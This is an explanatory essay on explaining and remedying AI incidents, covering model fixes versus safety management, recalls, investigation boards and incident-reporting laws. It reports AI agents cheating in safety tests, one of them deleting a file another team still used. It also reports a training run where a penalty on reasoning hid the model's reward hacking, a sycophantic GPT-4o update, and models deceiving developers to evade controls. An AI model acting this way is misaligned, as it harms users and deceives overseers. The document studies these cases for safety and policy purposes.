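Model fixes are easier to measure than changes to safety management because testers can give a model the same task many times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the safety firm Gray Swan that give agents opportunities to cheat. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These models differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't show what any particular fix achieved. A developer could measure a fix's effect by running the tests on the same model before and after it.

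### Repairing the wrong fault

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces what AECL did after each overdose.

The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received an overdose.

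After the second accident, AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position and redesigned that part. Although AECL claimed that the redesign made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, it admitted that it wasn't certain of the cause, and four more overdoses followed.

In 1986 staff at a Texas hospital worked out how two of the Therac-25 overdoses had happened. If an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within eight seconds, the software missed the correction. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and edit entries. The last overdose, in Washington State, came from a different software error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped a check of the turntable.

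An earlier machine, the Therac-20, also had the editing error, but separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings didn't match. AECL had left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection, which would protect patients even from software errors that nobody had found. The case therefore shows the danger of repairing one suspected fault and assuming it was the only one, not that technical fixes fail in general.

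Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like these are unusual. Most computer-related accidents they knew of came from flawed requirements, for example because the designers forgot to cover a situation. A language model is harder to repair in either case, because its developer can't find and correct a single faulty line.

### Hiding the fault

Fixing a model can also make a fault harder to see. In training, a model may learn shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally affected the model's written reasoning.

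Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the fix by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that it worked very well.

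In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though the experiment was small. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is a form of safety management because it restricts what Google's engineers may do to a model.

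### Six lessons from earlier disasters

Safety management can fail in its own ways. Kroll and colleagues describe six lessons that they believe AI companies have not learned from disasters in other industries.

| Lesson | Example from another industry | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | NASA launched the Challenger shuttle in colder weather than its rockets were designed for | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
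| Incentives work against safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Staff earn rewards for releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The Soviet Union hurried to build nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Companies release models in rapid succession to win a "race" |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying internal test | Managers sideline research on harms or route it through lawyers |
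| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Companies certify the model and neglect the system around it |
| Designers push responsibility onto users | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | A nurse gets the blame for missing a chatbot's mistake |

Chernobyl is a doubtful example of safe components, because inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, which was a serious design flaw. The list also covers only organizations that had disasters. Because it leaves out the many companies that rush and never have one, it can't show how much rushing raises the risk. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for in a hazard review than as a measure of what causes accidents.

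Kroll and colleagues warn that a safety culture is not "an operating system to be installed". A company can appoint an official critic in a day, but experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the rest of the group sees the objections as a formality. Even sincere objections may achieve nothing, as when managers overruled several engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold. Critics need information, protection from retaliation and some real power over the decision.

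An organization can supply some of that power by deciding in advance which warnings will stop work. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Engineers don't have to argue for each delay, and managers who override the rule have to explain why afterward.

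Kroll and colleagues attribute the success of error budgets mainly to an industry campaign to make managers commit in advance to a long-term reputation for reliability, despite short-term pressure to release products. A company has less reason to make that commitment when the people harmed aren't its customers. Error budgets also allow some failure, which is reasonable for a spending dashboard but not for a machine that can kill a patient.

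Without such commitments, safety management can turn into symbolic compliance, in which a company appears to prioritize safety but carries on as before. It might publish a long report on a model's risks that no manager read before approving the launch. Kroll and colleagues found little research on whether AI developers' documentation of their data and models makes anyone safer. An outsider can test for symbolic compliance by asking for a case in which a review delayed or changed a product.

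### Evidence that safety management prevents accidents

Other industries have used formal safety management for decades. One of the better studies of it, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), examines American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an international safety standard that requires certain procedures but not a particular accident rate.

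Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Viswanathan and colleagues instead matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20 percent fewer cases of injury and illness than they would have had if they had followed the trend at the uncertified ones. Other changes at the certified workplaces, such as new managers, could still explain part of this difference. Among 5,147 Spanish companies, however, certification to the same standard was only loosely related to accident rates.

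Reviews find similarly mixed evidence. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (Thomas, 2012) found 37 relevant studies. Several reported lower accident rates at certified companies, but their findings differed on which parts of safety management mattered. The only randomized trial didn't measure accidents. *Occupational safety and health interventions* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025) covered 53 reviews and still described the evidence as sparse and varied. Only two focused on organizational and management measures.

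The evidence is weakest for rare disasters. Thomas found only four studies of high-hazard industries that used objective measures. In one, scores from a standard safety audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks. In another, a company's everyday safety record had no real relationship with its major accidents, so fewer minor injuries are poor evidence that a chemical plant is less likely to explode.

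Management's effect on disasters is hard to detect partly because disasters are rare. Suppose a type of plant has one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and good management prevents a fifth of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need data from about 350,000 years of operation with good management and as many without it. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that management has no effect on disasters.

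*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls, such as a guard that keeps hands out of a machine, reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody had to decide to use them. Measures aimed at groups or organizations worked better than attempts to change individual behavior. Combinations of organizational measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls. Efforts to improve the safety climate through feedback or leadership training had more modest effects.

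This favors model fixes over safety management less clearly than it may seem. A permission that software enforces also works without anyone remembering it, so narrowing a coding agent's role is more like installing a machine guard than running a training course. A rule telling employees to check the agent's work is closer to the training course. By analogy, the cloud company should narrow the agent's role before writing such a rule.

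None of these studies concerns AI companies. Most measure injuries to an organization's own workers, whereas AI incidents often harm outsiders, whose injuries the company may never hear about. The evidence makes it likely that good safety management can prevent some AI incidents, but it isn't enough to estimate how many. Model fixes have better evidence from controlled tests, but those tests don't show how much the fixes reduce harm in the real world either.

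### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies have recently adopted more safety management. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR. The organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

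Resident evaluators are meant to reveal bad news that employees might keep to themselves, and to check a company's claims about its own fixes. They don't change the model. The right to publish a warning doesn't include the power to stop a launch, so their effect depends on how managers and the public respond to a critical report.

Anthropic's training delay combines both kinds of remedy. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Halting work is safety management, but Anthropic intends some of the time for technical improvements. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Like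 an error budget, that pause makes a launch depend on a condition set beforehand, here a technical fix.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests that the delay will do little to slow AI down. The estimate is little evidence about whether the next model will be safer, which will depend on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

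### Choosing and combining remedies

A sensible rule is to begin with the measure that prevents the most harm for its cost, and then ask whether a second one is worth adding for the harm that remains. Suppose a problem does harm worth *H* a year and the first measure removes a share *a* of it. A second measure, which costs *C* a year, would remove a share *b* of the rest. It is worth adding when

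*b* × (1 − *a*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files that other people need, costing its users $10 million a year. The developer expects retraining to prevent 70 percent of this harm, which would leave $3 million. Asking for confirmation before each deletion would cost $1 million a year in lost time and prevent 80 percent of the remaining harm, saving $2.4 million. Both measures are worthwhile, but the developer should add the confirmation step first because it can be done within days.

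The answer depends heavily on *a*, which the developer has to estimate. If the developer were as confident as AECL was about the Therac-25 switch, it would expect retraining to reduce the harm by a factor of 100,000, to only $100, and the confirmation step would look like a waste of money. The developer should keep that step until it has measured the effect of retraining in real use, by counting deleted files rather than relying on what the agent writes about them.

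The rule gives a different answer for a one-off misuse. Suppose an office worker has a chatbot write a fake invoice and uses it to steal $40,000 from their employer. As with a phishing email, the request would have been hard for the model to distinguish from an honest one. The employer could require a second person to approve payments to new suppliers, which would also catch a fake invoice that someone typed by hand. A model fix would then prevent little further harm.

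But the reported theft may not be the only one. The chatbot's developer should search its records for similar requests. If it finds the same trick at 50 companies, the problem is recurring, even though each employer has seen it only once. The potential harm also matters. If the user had asked for help growing a dangerous virus, even a small chance of a second attempt could justify a filter.

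## Recalls and systemic investigations in public oversight

Companies choose most remedies for AI incidents, but a government can order a remedy or hold an investigation. In a recall, a regulator decides whether a product has a safety defect and, if it does, makes the manufacturer correct it. In a systemic investigation, a public body looks at causes ranging from the machine to managers and regulators, then recommends changes without deciding who is liable. Recalls roughly correspond to technical explanations of incidents, and systemic investigations to sociotechnical ones.

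### NHTSA and the NTSB

For road safety, the United States gives recalls and systemic investigations to separate agencies. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, oversees recalls under a 1966 law covering defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, and must repair the vehicles, replace them or refund the buyers. NHTSA can demand documents, investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court. NHTSA rarely has to order one, because most companies recall vehicles "voluntarily", knowing that an order could follow.

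The NTSB investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, and its recommendations are not binding. It chooses which road crashes to examine and can subpoena evidence. It lets the companies and agencies involved help gather facts but not take part in the analysis. Federal law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to withhold information.

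| | Recall (NHTSA) | Systemic investigation (NTSB) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the vehicle have a safety defect? | Why did this happen, and what would prevent it from happening again? |
| Trigger | A manufacturer's report, complaints or crash data | A crash or pattern that the board selects |
| Evidence | Failure records, tests and software versions | The same, plus interviews, training, staffing and rules |
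| Output | A remedy for every affected vehicle | A probable cause and recommendations |
| Binding on the company | Yes | No |

The NTSB began as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains NHTSA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975 because its investigators might have to criticize the department. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the board criticized NHTSA's hands-off approach to automated vehicles.

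NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. When a robotaxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car. The car, which belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

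A month later Cruise recalled 950 driving systems. The stated defect was that after some collisions the software could try to pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car still in this crash.

Cruise also hired two firms to review what had happened and published their reports in a single filing (Cruise, 2024). Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the technical causes. The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the other vehicle hit her, then tracked her only intermittently. It mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over. To prevent the collision, braking would have had to begin at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, but the software sent the command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

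Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. This finding is consistent with a recall for defective software if the software did what its engineers designed it to do and the design was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues would call such a design error a specification fault.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept several officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging unprompted. They discussed it in only one of that day's four meetings, after city officials had seen the full video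 and asked about it. A paralegal was mainly responsible for Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA, and the first two left out the dragging.

The law firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It recommended a small team to handle crises and another to deal with regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

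Both firms put Cruise's wider safety processes outside their scope, so neither examined why Cruise had put a car on the road that could move again a twentieth of a second after running someone over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines to draw safety lessons that neither firm had set out to find. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and seem to have understood almost at once that it was dragging her, but it had already started moving without waiting for them. Cruise's crisis team had to work out for itself, early the next morning, that the car had dragged her.

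Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit someone should need at least remote approval before it moves. The recall's narrower fix would have prevented the dragging in this crash, but not improved the car's caution around pedestrians or the flow of information from remote staff to managers.

The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report severely criticizes Cruise's most senior leaders, so the firm did not simply protect its client. But a company that commissions an investigation can limit how far up the corporate hierarchy it goes, which is a good reason to have a public investigator.

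### Waymo and the school buses

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In the incident that led to a federal investigation in October, a car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, according to NHTSA.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains a clear technical explanation from Waymo. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then incorrectly detected that they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

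The first known case was on September 22. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Since the cars already had the new software, the recall mainly put the defect and its history on the public record.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had instead asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on November 24, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents in the city and asked whether the company would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient. The district's remedy would have worked whatever the cause of the incidents, but it would have suspended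 the service for several hours a day.

The software fixes were not sufficient. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, and Education Week (2026) quotes the district's spokesperson as saying that violations continued after the recall. The NTSB opened an investigation on January 23.

One of those later incidents had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car correctly stopped on January 12 for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

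A supporter of the technical explanation can reasonably say that the car should have recognized the flashing lights without help, or refused to move while the stop arms were out. An investigator would also want to know what the assistant could see, how much time and training the assistant had, and why one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. The recall report doesn't cover these questions, but the NTSB can examine them, with Waymo and the school district as parties to its investigation. That investigation was still open when the NTSB published these preliminary facts in March 2026.

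It is unclear whether the behavior has stopped. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. The recall clearly didn't end the problem, though a later change may have. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, as inautonews' *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports. This suggests improvement, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools close for much of the summer.

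Human drivers also pass school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, and Waymo considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The company also says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A good overall record doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place, because fixing the defect would improve the record. The record is more relevant to the district's request, because a ban during school hours could put more human drivers on the same streets.

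A recall can also change how a company uses its product. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November 2026 that each covered 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled them to, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. Waymo had not finished a repair for that fault, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. California had already banned them from its freeways.

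### Corrective action and reporting in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives authorities the power to recall AI systems. Under the Act, a recall means getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it, while a withdrawal means keeping it from reaching new deployers. A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also presents a serious enough risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

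After a serious incident, the provider must also investigate, without first altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule matters for software that a company can replace overnight. These duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

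The duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models began earlier, on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers analyze the root cause of each serious incident. Ezell and colleagues criticized the third draft for not explaining how to do this. The final code is more specific and has developers identify which of the model's outputs led to the incident and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failed or evaded safeguards.

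This is still mainly a technical analysis. After the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, a developer could have answered by describing the reward signals, without mentioning that managers had launched the update despite testers' doubts. Regulators who want to learn about such decisions will have to ask separately.

### Reporting in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident that count:

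- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can require a report before anyone suffers harm. The threshold excludes nearly all the incidents in public databases, including wrongful arrests, invented court citations and the Kiro outage. The developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a short statement and say whether it involved internal use of a model, but doesn't have to identify a cause.

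New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version would have covered only incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final law adopts California's definition. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so. If auditors look for weaknesses in management, they could find some that a short incident report would leave out.

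Companies can report only the incidents they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also point out that other high-risk industries study near misses to find hazards before they cause harm, but AI has no widely used system for collecting them.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement that has since developed as licensing in practice.

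The episode shows that a developer can recall a hosted model from every user at once, because the model runs on servers the developer controls. Car owners, by contrast, often ignore recall notices for years.

The order against Anthropic was a poor substitute for a recall in other respects. Waymo's school bus recall left the cars in service with one behavior changed, whereas the order removed both models for every purpose, including harmless ones. Export controls protect national security and foreign policy, so the department didn't have to prove a defect or publish a history of the problem, like the one for Waymo's recall. The models' return is therefore weak evidence that anyone had made them safer.

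A better-designed recall power could let a regulator choose a smaller remedy. The regulator might require the developer to restore an earlier version, disable one tool or block one kind of request while engineers work on a repair. It could also require a public explanation, with security details removed. Acting quickly could still disrupt a hospital or a power company that depends on the model, because it may need time to switch to another.

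### Why released weights can't come back

A developer can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are already public, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and make more copies. The developer can still take down its own download page, which is a withdrawal in the EU's sense.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model, and 99 percent of them agree to replace it with a safer version. That would be an excellent result for a car recall, but the other 100 people still have the old model, and any of them can share it with everyone else. The people most likely to refuse the replacement are also those who want the dangerous behavior.

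Regulators can still act against companies that offer the model as a service or build it into products. That would reduce accidental harm, because most businesses want to obey the law, but it would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse. The useful decisions about misuse come before release, when the developer can still test the model or keep the weights private.

### An investigation board for AI

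In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modeled on the NTSB. The case for such a board is strong when the organization involved in an incident controls most of the evidence, as with the strike on the school in Minab or the Cruise crash. A board with subpoena power could obtain logs, approvals and testimony that journalists can't, and it could criticize regulators as well as companies.

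The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. In a 2024 report, it blamed an intrusion into Microsoft's email service on avoidable mistakes and an inadequate security culture. But the board had no subpoena power, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were examining an attack on telephone companies. An AI board would need a law that protects its independence and gives it access to evidence.

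Delay is a more serious objection. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and in that time an AI developer may replace a model several times. Lessons about supervision or launch decisions would stay useful much longer than an analysis of one model's errors. A board could also publish early findings, as the NTSB did about the remote assistant in the Waymo case. It would need the power to make companies preserve records immediately, because some developers delete conversations after 30 days.

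A board could examine only a few of the many incidents each year. It should probably include some that did little harm but whose cause could recur widely, not just the deadliest. Few people combine knowledge of AI models with experience in investigating organizations, and many of them work for the companies the board would investigate.

Congress has concentrated on regulation instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put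 government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

These powers resemble NHTSA's more than the NTSB's. A regulator could use them to stop a dangerous release, while a board like the NTSB could only recommend stopping it. But a regulator that had approved a model would have an interest in defending its approval after an incident, the same conflict that led Congress to separate the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. Government evaluators inside a company might see how managers make decisions, though they too could become reluctant to criticize work they had watched for months.

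Making developers liable could also discourage employees from talking to investigators. The NTSB's rules are a compromise, because they keep the board's conclusions out of court but still let victims sue using other evidence.

### What each instrument would miss alone

| If governments used only | They would miss | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | Failures by people and procedures around the product | The remote assistant who misidentified a school bus |
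| Systemic investigations | The chance to stop harm quickly | A faulty software release that stays in use until the final report |
| Incident reporting | Harm below the threshold, and causes that nobody has to explain | A wrongful arrest after a facial recognition match |
| Approval before release | Faults that arrive with later updates or appear only in use | Waymo's August 2025 software change |

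Even with all four, somebody would still need to check whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA is checking Waymo's school bus fix through a recall query, though it opened the query almost a year after the company finished installing the software. When a regulator accepts a remedy for an AI model, it could set a date for such a check and specify which records the developer must keep for it.

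## What disciplines and interests gain from each explanation

A regulator that thinks model defects cause most AI incidents will mainly hire machine learning engineers to check whether remedies worked, while one that thinks organizations cause most of them will want accident investigators and people who study workplaces. The choice of explanation also affects which research gets funding and which companies have legal duties. Many of the people arguing about AI incidents therefore have a stake in which explanation is accepted.

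### Four professions and one wrongful arrest

Suppose police arrest an innocent person after a facial recognition match. Four kinds of expert would probably start with different questions.

| | First question | Convincing evidence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning safety researcher | How often does the software match the wrong person? | Repeatable tests of several algorithms | Retrain or replace the software |
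| Safety engineer | What should have kept a false match from leading to an arrest? | A hazard analysis and records of each safeguard | Require independent evidence before an arrest |
| Social scientist | Why did detectives trust the match, and whose photos were in the gallery? | Interviews, observation and arrest records | Change incentives, training or the gallery |
| Lawyer | Who owed the arrested person a duty, and did they breach it? | Documents and testimony that a court will accept | Compensation or a new legal duty |

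Safety engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people build these arguments for AI. Lawyers pay more attention to who has to act. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) starts with the harm a rule is meant to address and treats model developers, application deployers, platforms and end users as separate points where a rule could apply.

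LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the legal duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable models can depend on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain why.

### The sociotechnical complaint

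In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models and planned a summit on AI safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only "a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI."

They may still consider technical work useful, and their claim is easier to defend if it means that technical work can't succeed alone. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

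In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out users and working procedures, and therefore remedies such as training requirements and bans on certain uses.

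Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that people confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because someone can use an accurate facial recognition system to persecute a minority. It isn't necessary either. Airlines can safely use imperfect weather forecasts because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also criticizes the survey for discussing malfunctions in terms of what users intend. Once developers know how a system malfunctions in use, the harm is foreseeable, and ordinary users can't be expected to prevent it. His sociotechnical explanation therefore places more responsibility on developers and deployers. He even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, but his reasons better support his narrower advice that simpler models will often be the better choice where errors are dangerous.

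In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study AI safety researchers, whom they describe as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's ideas come partly from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. It sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Its members have a continuing influence on public debate because they work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

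The study helps explain why the community's ideas get money and attention, but it doesn't show whether they are true. It also gives outsiders a reason to check whether the group is overlooking something. A similar study of sociotechnical researchers would presumably find favorite conferences, funders and shared texts too.

### The reply from people who work on models

Defenders of work on models can reply that some failures begin in training, where deployers can't see or correct them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of a model that learns to deceive people. Its users generally couldn't detect the deception and might be its victims.

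Organizations also can't manage a problem without measuring it. Dobbe's aviation example supports this reply, because pilots can prepare for bad forecasts only if somebody knows how often forecasts are wrong. An airline that couldn't tell whether forecasts failed once a week or once a year wouldn't know how much spare fuel to carry.

Another complaint is that broad social diagnoses often don't lead to a testable repair. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. An engineer told that a model should be more just may not know what to change. This is a fair criticism of vague recommendations, but repairs outside the model can also be tested. For example, a police force could require independent evidence in half its districts, then compare how many arrests in each half relied on a match alone.

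A social diagnosis can lead to a measurable change in a model. At the workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a model. The researchers trained one version on the public's rules and another on the developer's. The two performed equally well, and the public's version showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

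Technical research can also support a sociotechnical conclusion. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that optimizes only some of what a person cares about will eventually make that person much worse off, because it sacrifices everything else. Hadfield-Menell told the workshop that the same mathematics applies to groups. If a recommender system ignores what one group cares about, it may harm that group, not just fail to benefit it. Some participants questioned how well the assumptions fit real systems.

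### How far apart the researchers are

The technical and sociotechnical explanations partly correspond to two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace them to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. However, some ethics researchers develop mathematical measures of fairness, and some safety researchers study governance.

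Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) try to bring the two closer in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a practical problem in existing systems. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary safety engineering and should welcome people who don't share its concern about human extinction. But one of their search terms was "robust", a common word in ordinary machine learning, and they excluded the web forums where much of the discussion of extinction happens. Their review shows that plenty of practical safety research exists, but it doesn't show that this research is typical of the community Ahmed and colleagues describe.

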